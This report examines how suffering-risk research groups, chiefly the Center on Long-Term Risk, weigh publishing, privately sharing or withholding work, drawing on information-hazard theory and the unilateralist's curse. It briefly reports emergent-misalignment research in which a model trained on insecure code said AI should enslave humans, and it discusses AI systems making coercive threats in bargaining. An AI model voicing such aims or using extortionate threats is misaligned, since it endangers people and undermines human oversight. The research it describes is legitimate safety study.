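# How suffering-risk research organizations decide what to publish, share privately or withhold

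## Suffering-risk research and the groups that do it

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. A few small organizations study how such outcomes could come about and what might prevent them. The best funded is the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity in London. In its report on 2021, CLR said that much of its research stays unpublished because making s-risks more salient might do harm. Donors and outside researchers therefore have to judge the field without reading all of its work, and the people inside it have to decide whether to publish each draft, share it with a few chosen readers or withhold it.

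### What counts as an s-risk

The usual definition of an s-risk comes from a 2016 essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Baumann (2017) points out in *S-risk FAQ* that "significant" here means significant relative to expected future suffering. Someone who expects a good deal of suffering in a heavily populated future will therefore need a correspondingly larger catastrophe before calling it an s-risk. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours uses a simpler threshold in its *S-risks* profile, vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far.

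How likely s-risks seem depends on how bad an outcome must be to count as one. 80,000 Hours thinks the future will very likely contain at least some suffering, and that there could be more of it than in all of the past if many more individuals exist. But people who talk about s-risks often mean outcomes worse than human extinction, which 80,000 Hours guesses are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction.

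Researchers sort s-risks by cause. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses three categories that Baumann proposed. Incidental s-risks are side effects of a large undertaking, as factory farming is a side effect of the demand for cheap meat. A future version might exploit sentient digital minds for computation. Agential s-risks come from intelligent beings who cause harm on purpose. Natural s-risks arise without an agent, and the usual example is wild animal suffering that also occurs on other planets.

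CLR puts most of its effort into one agential scenario, conflict between advanced AI systems. Two such systems, each controlling large resources, might want incompatible things. One might threaten to create suffering on an enormous scale unless the other gives way, choosing this threat because the other cares about preventing suffering. If the other refuses, perhaps because it has committed itself never to yield to threats, the first may carry out the threat to keep its word credible, even if neither system wants suffering for its own sake. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a second research group in the field, also describes how agents in an escalating conflict might threaten worst-case outcomes to force an opponent to yield.

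The scenario depends on contested assumptions. If the victims are digital minds, they must be able to suffer, which is possible under only some theories of consciousness. The scenario also assumes AI systems powerful enough to carry out such threats without anyone stopping them.

### The moral views behind the research

Longtermism, one of two ethical positions that lead people to this work, is the view that shaping the long-term future is a central moral priority. DiGiovanni describes it as combining a moral claim, that future beings matter and may vastly outnumber those alive now, with an empirical claim, that people today can predictably do something to help them. Critics especially dispute the empirical claim, because the effects of an action over centuries may be so hard to foresee that nobody can tell whether it raises or lowers the chance of an s-risk. Philosophers call this problem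 cluelessness. DiGiovanni replies that some changes, such as the rise of a powerful AI with fixed goals, could lock the world into a state that lasts a very long time. An intervention then needs only to influence which state the world enters, and the world may enter that state fairly soon. He concedes that it could still be very hard to tell which of these states is more dangerous.

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. Weaker versions hold that suffering weighs more than happiness, so an act that adds to suffering must also produce a much greater amount of good. Stronger versions give absolute priority to preventing certain kinds of suffering and hold that no amount of happiness could justify more of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) places itself in this family. It writes on its *About us* page that extreme suffering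 "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness", and it sets this priority within a commitment to cooperate with people who hold other values.

A person can favor s-risk research without sharing these views. Almost every moral theory counts extreme suffering as bad, but theories disagree widely about what is good, so someone unsure which theory is right may see preventing the worst outcomes as a relatively safe choice. Another reason is that few people work on the problem, so the best opportunities may still be open. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering symmetrically, can accept both arguments and still give priority to preventing extinction if they expect the future to be good overall and think s-risks are improbable.

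### From the Foundational Research Institute to CLR

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). FRI had no expenses in 2013, when volunteers did all its work, and spent $28,422 in 2014, according to CLR's *Transparency* page (2026). Its parent was the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity named after effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to benefit others as much as possible. EAF also coordinated that movement in the German-speaking countries until 2018. It then narrowed its aims to s-risks, and the team moved to London in late 2019.

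On 6 March 2020 the group renamed FRI the Center on Long-Term Risk and stopped using EAF as a public brand. Some of the reasons that Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) gave bear on publication. The word "institute" suggested a body that mainly produces academic papers, but the group also made grants, hosted workshops and worked on subjects where academic publication is less common. The staff left "suffering" out of the name because, in their experience, academics associated the word with direct charity or activism. They put it in the tagline and mission statement instead, so the aim remained public.

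The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was registered with the Charity Commission for England and Wales on 7 July 2021 and became an independent UK charity at the end of that year. Its registered purposes include conducting research into emerging technologies and publishing "the useful results thereof to the general public". The trustees can exercise some judgment over which results are useful, but publication is part of the charity's purpose. The Effective Altruism Foundation wound itself up. According to its notices, its Swiss foundation has been "in formal liquidation" since 16 December 2024. The Swiss foundation passed donations on to CLR and ceased operations in 2025.

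CRS, a separate organization, writes about suffering-focused ethics as well as s-risks, and much of its output is free books and essays for general readers. CLR's research is more technical, and by the time of its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) it had settled into two streams. One covers "personas", the characters that language models take on, and in particular malevolent ones. The other covers safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way AI systems bargain that leave every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. Tobias Baumann, a member of CRS's founding-era team, has been a CLR trustee since December 2021. CRS relies on individual donors, and CLR mostly on grants.

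### The size of the field

A September 2022 profile by 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks. The organizations' own figures fit that estimate. In the table, the figures for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) come from its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) and its *Team* page. Those for the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) come from its 2025 fundraising post.

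| Group and date | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| CLR, 2020 | about 10 full-time equivalents | |
| CLR, 2021 (planned) | 13.7 full-time equivalents | budget of $1.83 million |
| CLR, 2023 | 13 on average | £2.01 million spent |
| CLR, 2024 | 17 on average | £2.36 million spent |
| CLR, November 2026 | 9, plus 4 research affiliates | |
| CRS, late 2025 | 7 people, about 5 full-time equivalents | about $125,000 a year; at least $200,000 expected for 2026 |

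CLR's research in 2024 was smaller than its spending suggests. Staff costs were about £857,000, little more than a third of the total. Rent and maintenance came to another £602,000, and the charity wrote off £282,000 in depreciation, largely because it was giving up its office. Six of the nine staff listed on its team page in November 2026 do research, and only two of those six do conceptual work, which includes questions about threats and bargaining.

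CLR's executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January 2025. Two people succeeded him, and one of them, the research director Mia Taylor, left in August, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). In a group this small, a single departure can leave nobody to write up a line of work, so a promised paper may fail to appear for that reason.

### What a researcher can do with a sensitive draft

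An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term and drew up a typology of such hazards. An attention hazard is an information hazard in which the harm comes from drawing attention to an idea, even one that is already public.

Writing about the AI conflict scenario can create both kinds of danger. The content of a detailed analysis of which threats would work best against which opponents could help someone make them. A lively popular article might contain nothing new but still give the idea of such threats to someone who would never have looked for it. CLR's worry about salience is mostly of this second kind, which is harder to assess because the danger can remain even if the information is already on the internet.

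Take a researcher who has worked out which AI systems would be most prone to making threats of this sort, and how a target might protect itself. Several courses are open:

- Do not write it. Nobody can leak or misuse a text that does not exist, but colleagues cannot find the mistakes in it either, and someone else may spend months repeating the work.
- Keep it internal. Colleagues can criticize the draft and build on it. They probably share many of the author's assumptions.
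- Circulate it privately. The author sends the draft to chosen readers, such as safety staff at an AI company who could act on it. The quality of the criticism then depends on who is on the list, and any reader can pass the draft on.
- Publish a reframed version. The author might keep the advice on protection and drop the ranking of threats, or present the whole thing as a problem in bargaining theory without mentioning suffering.
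- Publish in full. Anyone can check the argument and anyone can use it, including people the author would not have chosen.

Selective disclosure means publishing some work, sharing some only with chosen readers, and withholding the rest. CLR's accounts for 2024 describe a similar mix of posts on public forums, internal documents sent to individual outside researchers, and work not yet shared with anyone.

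### Withholding, framing and not finishing

Arguments about secrecy in this field tend to conflate three things that call for different responses. Withholding means that someone has decided to keep usable work from the public. Private circulation is a partial form of withholding, since a few outsiders can read the work. Framing means that the work is published, but the author or the organization has shaped its emphasis, vocabulary or degree of confidence with people's reactions in mind. Not finishing means that the work was never ready for release, because the money ran out, the author left or the idea turned out weaker than it had seemed.

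Withholding, framing and unfinished work therefore draw different complaints. Critics of withholding want access to the work, or at least a reason for being denied it. Access does not help with framing, because the text is already public and readers still don't know what the author would have written without the pressure. When work is unfinished, critics may fairly call the organization slow or badly run, but not secretive.

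Withheld and unfinished work look alike from outside, since no paper is published in either case. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) does not always distinguish them. In accounts of its work, it has grouped together research that "has not yet been shared", whether that research serves only to inform later work or is due for publication. CLR was a little more precise in its 2025 review, where it described experiments on what makes AI systems spiteful as "not yet published" but said that much of its research on when to intervene against s-risks "remains non-public". Even there, it did not say whether fear of harm was the reason. In mid-2026, CLR attributed slow progress on its bargaining research to "very limited capacity", a reason unrelated to hazards.

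Caution about publication may also produce unfinished work, because a researcher who suspects that a draft will never be shared outside the organization has little reason to spend another month polishing it. Some ideas are never written down at all, either because the researcher fears what the text might do, which is withholding at its earliest stage, or because the researcher has more important work to do. A count of CLR's unpublished documents would therefore be a poor measure of how much it withholds, since it would include drafts that nobody had time to finish and miss ideas that researchers were afraid to write down.

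## What the Center on Long-Term Risk publishes, shares privately and withholds

The annual reviews of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) are the fullest record of what it holds back. In them, staff tell donors what they released during the year and, in vaguer terms, what they did not.

### Workshops and internal drafts in 2019 and 2020

The group was not always wary of publicity. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) describes the years up to 2016 as a time of early research and of making effective altruists aware of s-risks. In 2017 the group began to share its work with other researchers who study the long-term future, which led to three workshops in 2019.

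The workshops in Berlin in March and near London in November were mainly for junior researchers or a mix of junior and senior ones. The May workshop, in the San Francisco Bay Area, brought together 21 researchers in AI safety and strategy from organizations including DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The group circulated nine internal articles and working papers among workshop participants that year and sent a newsletter to about 70 researchers. It also invited readers of its annual review to get in touch if they wanted to comment on internal drafts, so people outside its network could ask for unpublished work, though staff didn't have to share it.

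Staff listed research output among their mistakes for 2019. They were satisfied with their internal drafts but had produced less written work than they intended, whether for publication or only for peers. They would be unlikely to have called this a mistake if they had withheld the drafts on purpose, so unfinished work probably explains much of the gap between drafts and publications.

The next year, 2020, was similar. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) judged that its successes were mostly in building capacity and making internal progress, "rather than public research dissemination". Staff gave talks at seven organizations, including OpenAI and the funder Open Philanthropy, but could not hold workshops because of the pandemic. CLR's list of public research for the year has ten entries, one of which covers four posts on moral philosophy by Lukas Gloor. Eight of the ten are papers or forum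 posts about bargaining between agents or about forecasting AI.

A plan to publish can fail for reasons other than the danger of the material. In early 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann published a forum post on malevolent actors, such as dictators with strongly sadistic or psychopathic traits. CLR then did more internal work on the subject and planned to publish parts of it in 2021, together with a post on how a preference for creating suffering might arise in an AI system. Neither is among its publications for 2021. In *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, CLR staff explained that a key person in this area had been ill for most of the year. In 2023 CLR published a post on a closely related question, how to make AI systems less likely to be spiteful.

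### The 2021 footnote and its repetition

CLR staff published twelve research reports in 2021, and research fellows and grantees added eight pieces. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at CLR, wrote or co-wrote six of the twelve reports, on AI timelines, forecasting and methods of reasoning. Four others were about bargaining or conflict between AI systems. None of the twelve titles contains "suffering" or "s-risk".

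In a footnote to the same review, staff explained why donors were not seeing more: "We consider raising the salience of s-risks as potentially harmful." They said that much of the research therefore remained unpublished, which made it difficult to give the public a coherent and informative account of progress. They did not estimate how much they were holding back or say which subjects it covered. Their explanation does not cover everything missing from the list, such as the delayed work on malevolence.

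The absence of "suffering" from the titles is only weak evidence of the same caution, because a large share of the listed papers are by one author whose main interest was forecasting.

CLR discussed s-risks with people it had chosen, despite its concern about salience. In early 2021 it ran two introductory seminars on the subject, with about fifteen participants each. Staff also built internal game-theoretic models of conflict, partly to help explain the subject to outside researchers and people at AI laboratories, and reported that the models had already led to some fruitful conversations. They said they might try podcasts and public talks in 2022, after revisiting their communication strategy.

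CLR repeated the footnote word for word twice in its review of 2022, once for each of the two research groups whose progress staff were assessing. CLR also reported in that review that the group studying conflict between AI systems had not shared a "significant majority" of its research that year with its target audiences, chiefly AI safety researchers and others who work on the long-term future.

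The Center on Long-Term Risk said that much of its unshared research was unfinished work on possible interventions and on tests of language models. Staff intended to include it in summaries for particular outsiders and, in some cases, to post it on a forum or submit it to an academic venue. In the same review, the Center also gave the danger of raising salience as a reason for not publishing, but it did not specify how much research each reason accounted for.

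In 2022, Kokotajlo and another researcher, Emery Cooper, also had many ideas that they had not written up. Many concerned evidential cooperation in large worlds, the theory that acting well by other agents' values makes it more likely that distant agents act well by ours. Kokotajlo left for OpenAI early in the year, and the review lists one of his documents as an unpublished Google Doc, "forthcoming". Some of this work was meant only for internal readers, but CLR conceded that it had been less successful than it would have liked at getting the rest to its audience.

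CLR sometimes got a better response from sharing work privately than from publishing it. It sent relevant internal documents to individual outside researchers, and it received some positive feedback on drafts of a series about when technical work can reduce conflict between AI systems. Few people engaged with the finished series when CLR posted it on two public forums. After that, a researcher might reasonably put more effort into choosing a few good readers than into polishing a post, even if the material were harmless.

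Staff wrote that being careful in how they communicated about s-risks also limited how they could recruit. They relied on calls and meetings with more than 150 people. They thought perhaps five to ten of these people might become really valuable members of the community. They expected growth to stagnate without some form of mass outreach among effective altruists.

### Research debt in 2023 and 2024

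The sentence about salience does not appear in the 2023 review, which Clifton wrote as executive director, or in the 2025 review. CLR did not retract it or say that its view had changed in either review. CLR also continued to report that important work was not public, so it kept up the practice after dropping the footnote.

Most of the non-public work that Clifton described concerned commitment races, in which each side tries to bind itself to a demand before the other does. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each acts before it can verify what the other has done, both may be bound to incompatible demands. Clifton thought CLR had made significant progress on how such races could cause conflict and on when safe Pareto improvements could prevent it. He listed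 two public documents and a forthcoming paper from this line of work, and said most of the rest was non-public.

He attributed this to the large "research debt" CLR had accumulated, not to danger. By this term he seems to have meant results that staff had reached but not yet put into a form others could use. For at least the first half of 2024, CLR's priority was to turn internal progress into something it could share.

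This could be slow. One example is the "overseer's manual", a planned guide for the people who supervise advanced AI systems on how to keep those systems from making catastrophic bargaining decisions. Staff were already developing material for it in 2022. At the end of 2023 Clifton thought CLR knew enough to write basic recommendations and planned to draft them within months. By the end of 2025 CLR had written shorter summaries of the internal work for collaborators, including a post on how AI systems would need to be wiser to avoid such mistakes. CLR's research page does not list a complete manual, though the reviews contain no sign that CLR suppressed it.

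Other internal ideas have become fully public. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces one of these, surrogate goals, to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did at the group in 2016. An agent adopts a surrogate goal when it starts to care about something new, in the hope that anyone who wants to threaten it will target that instead, so that a threat does less damage if carried out. Baumann first wrote about the idea publicly in a 2017 blog post, and Oesterheld later published a more rigorous treatment with Vincent Conitzer. The idea deals directly with how threats work, but it is now part of a public research program because it describes a defense against them.

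CLR's output in 2024 suggests that it paid off some of the debt. It published further work on safe Pareto improvements and an agenda for measuring dangerous tendencies in language models, which Clifton had promised the year before. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists 140 outputs since 2009, and the entries for recent years give a rough picture of the public side of its work:

| Year | Entries on CLR's research page |
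|---|---|
| 2017 | 21 |
| 2018 | 9 |
| 2019 | 7 |
| 2020 | 11 |
| 2021 | 12 |
| 2022 | 9 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | 7 |
| 2025 | 8 |
| 2026 | 15 |

These figures are crude because a short forum post counts as much as a journal article, and some entries are overview pages or separate parts of one series. The page also sorts work differently from the annual reviews. Both list twelve items for 2021, but the page lists Kokotajlo's essay on economic growth as a measure of AI progress under 2020 and includes academic papers that the review left out.

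Even so, the lowest number, five entries, is from 2023, when Clifton reported the research debt. One of the five is DiGiovanni's introductory guide to reducing s-risks, which explains the whole subject to newcomers. CLR published it within a year of repeating that raising the salience of s-risks might be harmful, so the footnote did not rule out every public explanation of the subject.

### The turn to "externally legible" research

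CLR has published more since then with a smaller staff, and much of the increase comes from a change of subject. In February 2025, Clifton's successors, Taylor and Cook, announced in *2025 Plans* that most of CLR's research effort would go into an "externally legible empirical agenda". They reasoned that many of the promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community, so CLR needed relationships with these groups. They wanted CLR to be known as a leader in one relevant area by the end of the year.

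The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had three candidates for that area: personas in language models, how models behave in long interactions with each other, and how to get AI assistants to contribute to strategic research. The second was closer to CLR's earlier work on conflict. "Legible" seems to have meant that outsiders could recognize the work as useful and judge it by their own standards. Taylor and Cook did not promise to release anything CLR had been holding back.

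CLR chose to study personas, and its best-known contribution concerns emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues, including CLR researchers, trained a language model to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, such as by saying that AI should enslave humans. They presented the work at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in 2026. CLR also led work on inoculation prompting, a technique in which researchers add to the training data an instruction that openly asks for an unwanted trait. When they later remove the instruction, the model shows much less of the trait than it would after ordinary training.

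Anyone in machine learning can read these papers and try to replicate them without accepting any view about astronomical suffering. Publishing them raises the salience of s-risks very little, so CLR could publish more without revising its earlier judgment about salience.

The strategic work that continued alongside is less open. In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) pointed readers to one public part of it, a memo on what makes an intervention against s-risks robust. CLR also ran unpublished experiments on whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful. None of the fifteen entries for 2026 is about these experiments. CLR might have found something worrying, or nothing interesting, or it might still be writing up the results.

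This looks more like a change of subject than a new disclosure policy. CLR moved most of its effort into a field where publication is normal and carries little of the risk it had worried about, and it kept part of its strategic research private. It has also become somewhat more open about its purposes. In *A case for model persona research*, posted in December 2025, three CLR researchers said they wanted to share their thinking on broader strategy and upcoming plans, which earlier reviews had mostly described in general terms.

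### What the current agendas reveal

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now has two research agendas on its website. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* states in the first sentence that the mission is to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering from powerful AI. It says that staff are most concerned about suffering that someone creates deliberately, and that they want to study traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in AI systems. This connects CLR's technical work to s-risks very openly. Taylor's 2024 measurement agenda, which the new one replaced, was already explicit about the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between AI systems.

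DiGiovanni posted the agenda on safe Pareto improvements on 20 April 2026. It is long and includes formal definitions and worked examples. In one example, two AI systems negotiate over what values to give a successor. One will demand half the influence whatever happens, and the other will demand 80% and trigger a doomsday device if refused. DiGiovanni shows how both could keep their demands but agree in advance that, if bargaining fails, each will attempt a takeover without any doomsday device, which would still be a conflict but a less destructive one. CLR is evidently willing to discuss threats in public at this level of abstraction, at least when the aim is to make them less harmful.

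The agenda also refers to unpublished work that readers cannot check. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé showed in an earlier paper that, under certain conditions, each side would prefer to take part in a safe Pareto improvement. The proof assumes that the two sides commit independently. In reality, one side might move first and try to influence the other, which could change the incentives. DiGiovanni writes that the unpublished work suggests the core argument does not depend on this assumption, though he adds that CLR needs to check this more precisely.

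DiGiovanni also has plans for a benchmark, a set of tests of how well AI models can do this kind of research. One task would ask a model to reproduce results in the theory that CLR has not published. For now, CLR's default is to keep the benchmark internal and not to give it to AI companies as a training target. DiGiovanni is concerned that training on such tests could improve models' conceptual reasoning in general, which might have harmful uses as well as good ones. This concern is separate from salience. It is more specific than the reason in the 2021 footnote and applies to an identifiable piece of work.

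CLR still shares work privately in other ways. DiGiovanni thanks several researchers outside CLR for significant input, including Paul Christiano and Lukas Finnveden. He suggests sharing examples of AI systems' bargaining mistakes with safety teams at AI companies, after more thought about whether the resulting interventions could backfire. CLR notes on its research page that prospective collaborators on these tests can also ask to join a private code repository. It has disclosed that the repository exists and roughly what the work is for, which gives outsiders more information than the earlier reviews did.

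### The transparency page

For several years, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had a page on its website that opened with a commitment to being "as transparent as possible" about its activities and to learning from its mistakes. The page was dated December 2021 but included later material, such as budgets for 2024. It also listed the trustees and had a link for anonymous feedback. A copy dated November 2025 still included the commitment.

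The version of the page that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) dated October 2026 no longer includes that promise, the mention of learning from mistakes, the feedback link or the trustees' names. CLR still publishes its budgets there and covers each year back to 2013. It has replaced the full wording of its charitable purposes with a summary, which still mentions publishing research and refers readers to the constitution for the rest.

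CLR has not explained the changes on the page, and the reason isn't clear from the wording alone. The changes probably matter less for research than they appear to, because the promise concerned CLR's "activities" and never committed it to publishing every result. While the promise stood, CLR twice repeated that much of its research was unpublished. In a summary of its website, CLR now describes the page as budgets, plans and annual reviews since 2013, which is also mostly what the old page contained. Readers have, however, lost a public standard to which they could hold the organization.

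### The Center for Reducing Suffering's books and podcasts

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has handled publicity very differently. In 2023 it released *Avoiding the Worst*, a book on s-risks, as an audiobook in commercial stores and as a free captioned video on YouTube. It also started a newsletter and added a web page introducing newcomers to s-risks and suffering-focused ethics. Baumann appeared on several podcasts, including one run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology. For 2024, CRS planned an introductory video course on s-risks and new books by Magnus Vinding and Teo Ajantaival (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2023). It sought donations for, among other things, a campaign to promote Vinding's book widely.

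CRS sometimes shares drafts openly. While Vinding was still writing his book, he posted a chapter online about healthy ways to face the work of reducing extreme suffering. CLR would more often have sent a draft at that stage to a few selected readers.

Despite this contrast, the two organizations are connected, since Baumann was a trustee of CLR while he was giving podcast interviews for CRS. CRS also writes largely for general readers, so its example is weak evidence on whether CLR should publish its most technical material. It is more relevant to the worry about salience, because a publicity campaign is meant to raise salience. CRS evidently thought the benefits of wider interest in the subject outweighed that risk.

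### No published review procedure

CLR's annual reviews, transparency pages and current agendas describe no formal procedure for deciding what it publishes. They mention no one who reviews drafts for hazards, no criteria for withholding a draft and no way for an author to appeal. CLR may have an internal procedure that it has not described, or it may leave the decision to authors and their managers, which would not be surprising in such a small group.

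The reviews give some indication of who had authority over research in general. In 2021 CLR gave wide-ranging authority to a group of lead researchers, who set priorities for themselves and their teams. In 2023 it replaced that arrangement with a single executive director. In 2022 staff wrote that the board's responsibilities included choosing CLR's leadership, discussing strategy and resolving serious conflicts, but they did not mention publication decisions. They had also planned to review all their policies systematically that year but did not have enough staff time.

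CLR said it sought criticism of its research in 2022 by submitting articles to journals and conferences and asking relevant outside researchers to comment on drafts. Those readers could judge whether an argument was sound, but CLR did not say whether it also asked them if the work was safe to publish.

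## The case for withholding research

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gave its donors a one-sentence argument for withholding research: making s-risks more salient might be harmful. Other documents by s-risk researchers contain further reasons, but the strongest arguments come from two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one with co-authors. The papers discuss dangerous information and decisions that any one of several people can make alone.

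### Reasons the researchers have given

Staff of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), then CLR's parent, wrote *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) for people who write about reducing suffering in the long-term future. Their main concern was that a rash reader might turn to violence. They also thought that graphic descriptions of suffering could provoke hasty decisions and distort readers' sense of how likely particular outcomes are. They recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks instead of how bad the future could be, partly because many theoretical articles already existed. Researchers could still share riskier material with each other in private documents, which Vollmer and colleagues thought would keep many of the benefits "without the risks". Some risk remains, since any recipient can forward a file, but a private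 document reaches far fewer people.

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, warned that a detailed account of one scenario could mislead researchers about where most of the risk lies, because people tend to treat an example that comes easily to mind as more typical than it is. He sketched many scenarios briefly instead. This concern applies even if no reader would misuse the research. It supports leaving out detail, but it gives little reason to withhold a whole paper.

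None of these researchers explained step by step how attention to s-risks could help cause one, or why a group should hesitate to publish a draft that its own staff think is safe. Bostrom's two papers help answer both questions. Vollmer and colleagues link to them but do not say how far the papers guide decisions about particular drafts, so any argument that applies Bostrom's work to s-risk research is partly a reconstruction.

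### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) catalogued ways true information can do harm, sorting them partly by the form in which the information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, someone with the right training who hears that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest. Demonstrating that a bomb is possible also makes others more likely to try to build one.

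S-risk research rarely creates a data hazard, because much of it concerns technology that does not exist yet. An analysis of what makes some threats more effective than others would be closer to an idea hazard. CLR's stated worry about salience mainly concerns attention hazards.

Drawing attention to a danger can help people who want to do harm, because they have many options and must find the ones that would work. Bostrom compared this to a search. If defenders publicly concentrate on viral attacks, an enemy may infer that viruses are a more promising weapon than conventional explosives. The better the defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more their conclusions help the enemy. A competent s-risk group has the same problem, since its job is to identify the worst outcomes that someone could realistically bring about.

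The way research is presented can also be hazardous. Bostrom described an evocation hazard, in which a vivid account triggers mental processes that a dry account of the same facts would not. The 2019 guidelines similarly warn about graphic descriptions. He also noted that able researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves. A group that published sensational accounts of future suffering could therefore drive away the people it most needs. Careful wording largely solves both problems, so they are stronger reasons to change how research is presented than to withhold it.

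Bostrom set out to list the possible harms of information without weighing them against its benefits, and he did not conclude that secrecy is usually wise. In many cases, he wrote, "the best response is no response", because knowledge does so much good and ignorance has dangers of its own. Where information needs some control, he preferred to consider milder measures, such as doing less research on a subject or choosing a safer format, before suppression. He added that when the danger comes from partial information, publishing more may be the remedy.

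### Why attention to s-risks could be harmful

Discussing natural s-risks, which arise without any agent, does not make them more likely, just as talking about an asteroid does not make it more likely to hit the Earth. For incidental s-risks, where suffering is a side effect of some other goal, attention seems more likely to help than to harm. Baumann describes the people responsible as indifferent to the suffering or unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it, and publicity might change their minds.

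Agential s-risks are those in which someone causes suffering on purpose. For such an outcome to occur, an agent must have a motive, think of the option and have the means to carry it out, and nobody else must stop them. Publishing research on these risks can give the idea to someone with a motive, but it can also help other people prepare a defense. Whether publication does harm on balance depends on which effect is larger, which in turn depends on who reads the work.

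Publishing research could help someone who wants to make threats, or give the idea to a sadistic or vengeful person. A rash reader could also accept a bleak forecast uncritically and commit violence to try to prevent the predicted outcome. That violence would be harmful whether or not an s-risk followed.

Threats add a complication because their effectiveness also depends on what the target knows. Bostrom pointed out that a blackmailer has no power over a target who is unaware of the blackmail. A paper that teaches people to take a threat seriously might therefore make them easier to exploit. But ignorance protects them only until somebody explains the threat, and a target who has already studied the problem may have found a way to make threats less damaging. CLR's published work on surrogate goals is an attempt to do this. Ignorance would offer even less protection in a conflict between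 advanced AI systems, since a system able to carry out such a threat could presumably explain it.

Another weakness of the salience argument is that threatening what an opponent cares about is an ancient tactic, and a highly capable AI system would hardly need a research paper to discover it. Someone seeking a concession from a government would also usually find more ordinary threats easier to make and more convincing. A defender of secrecy can reply that many dangerous people are not very inventive and pick up their methods from others. This reply is persuasive for human readers and for specific new analysis, but much less so for the general idea that powerful AI systems might make threats.

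DiGiovanni thinks any given agent is unlikely to aim to create suffering. If so, a technical paper with a few hundred readers will probably reach nobody who would misuse it. Popular coverage might reach a few such people among millions of others, so a group has some reason to be more careful about publicity than about specialist publication. CLR's footnote, which referred to the salience of s-risks in general, is plausible for agential s-risks, the kind CLR mostly studies, but doubtful for the subject as a whole.

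### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several groups have reached the same sensitive result, and each would publish it only if it expected publication to do more good than harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if any group can release the result alone, such results will be published too often, even if no group is selfish or reckless. Some groups will overestimate the value of publishing and others will underestimate it, and the most optimistic group's estimate determines whether the result is published. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

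In their model, publication has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of N groups estimates V with some random error. A group wrongly approves a harmful publication when its error is large enough to make the estimate positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, the probability of a wrong approval is p = 1 − F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N groups decline with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of them publishes is therefore

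P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five groups decide independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful paper, the chance that all five decline is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. In an example by Bostrom and colleagues, publication has a true value of −1, and each group's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single group would then publish by mistake about 16% of the time, and with four groups the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%.

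Only people who know a draft's contents can release it, and sharing it privately increases the number of people who can. A group that sends a sensitive draft to ten outside researchers gains ten critics, but any one of them could then decide alone to release it.

The 41% figure also depends on the groups making errors independently, but s-risk researchers read the same papers and sometimes sit on each other's boards. If all five groups always made the same mistakes, the chance of the harmful paper being published would be 10%, the same as for a single group. If they shared only some mistakes, the chance would usually be between 10% and 41%. However, shared errors also make consultation less useful, because colleagues with the same blind spots will not correct each other.

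#### When anyone can block publication

By the same arithmetic, useful research is more likely to be withheld when any one group can block publication. Suppose that publishing a paper would be beneficial, that all five groups must agree to it, and that each wrongly objects with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one objects and blocks the paper is again 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Bostrom and colleagues describe such cases as formally equivalent to the original problem with the sign reversed. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others support.

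No s-risk organization can stop another from publishing. But a veto can easily develop inside an organization, for example if five colleagues read each draft and any one of them can block it. A veto can also develop across a small field if researchers agree never to publish anything a colleague elsewhere considers hazardous. The table compares rules for five groups or reviewers who each err independently with probability 0.1.

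| Rule | Chance that a harmful paper comes out | Chance that a beneficial paper does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any one can veto | 0.001% | 41% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

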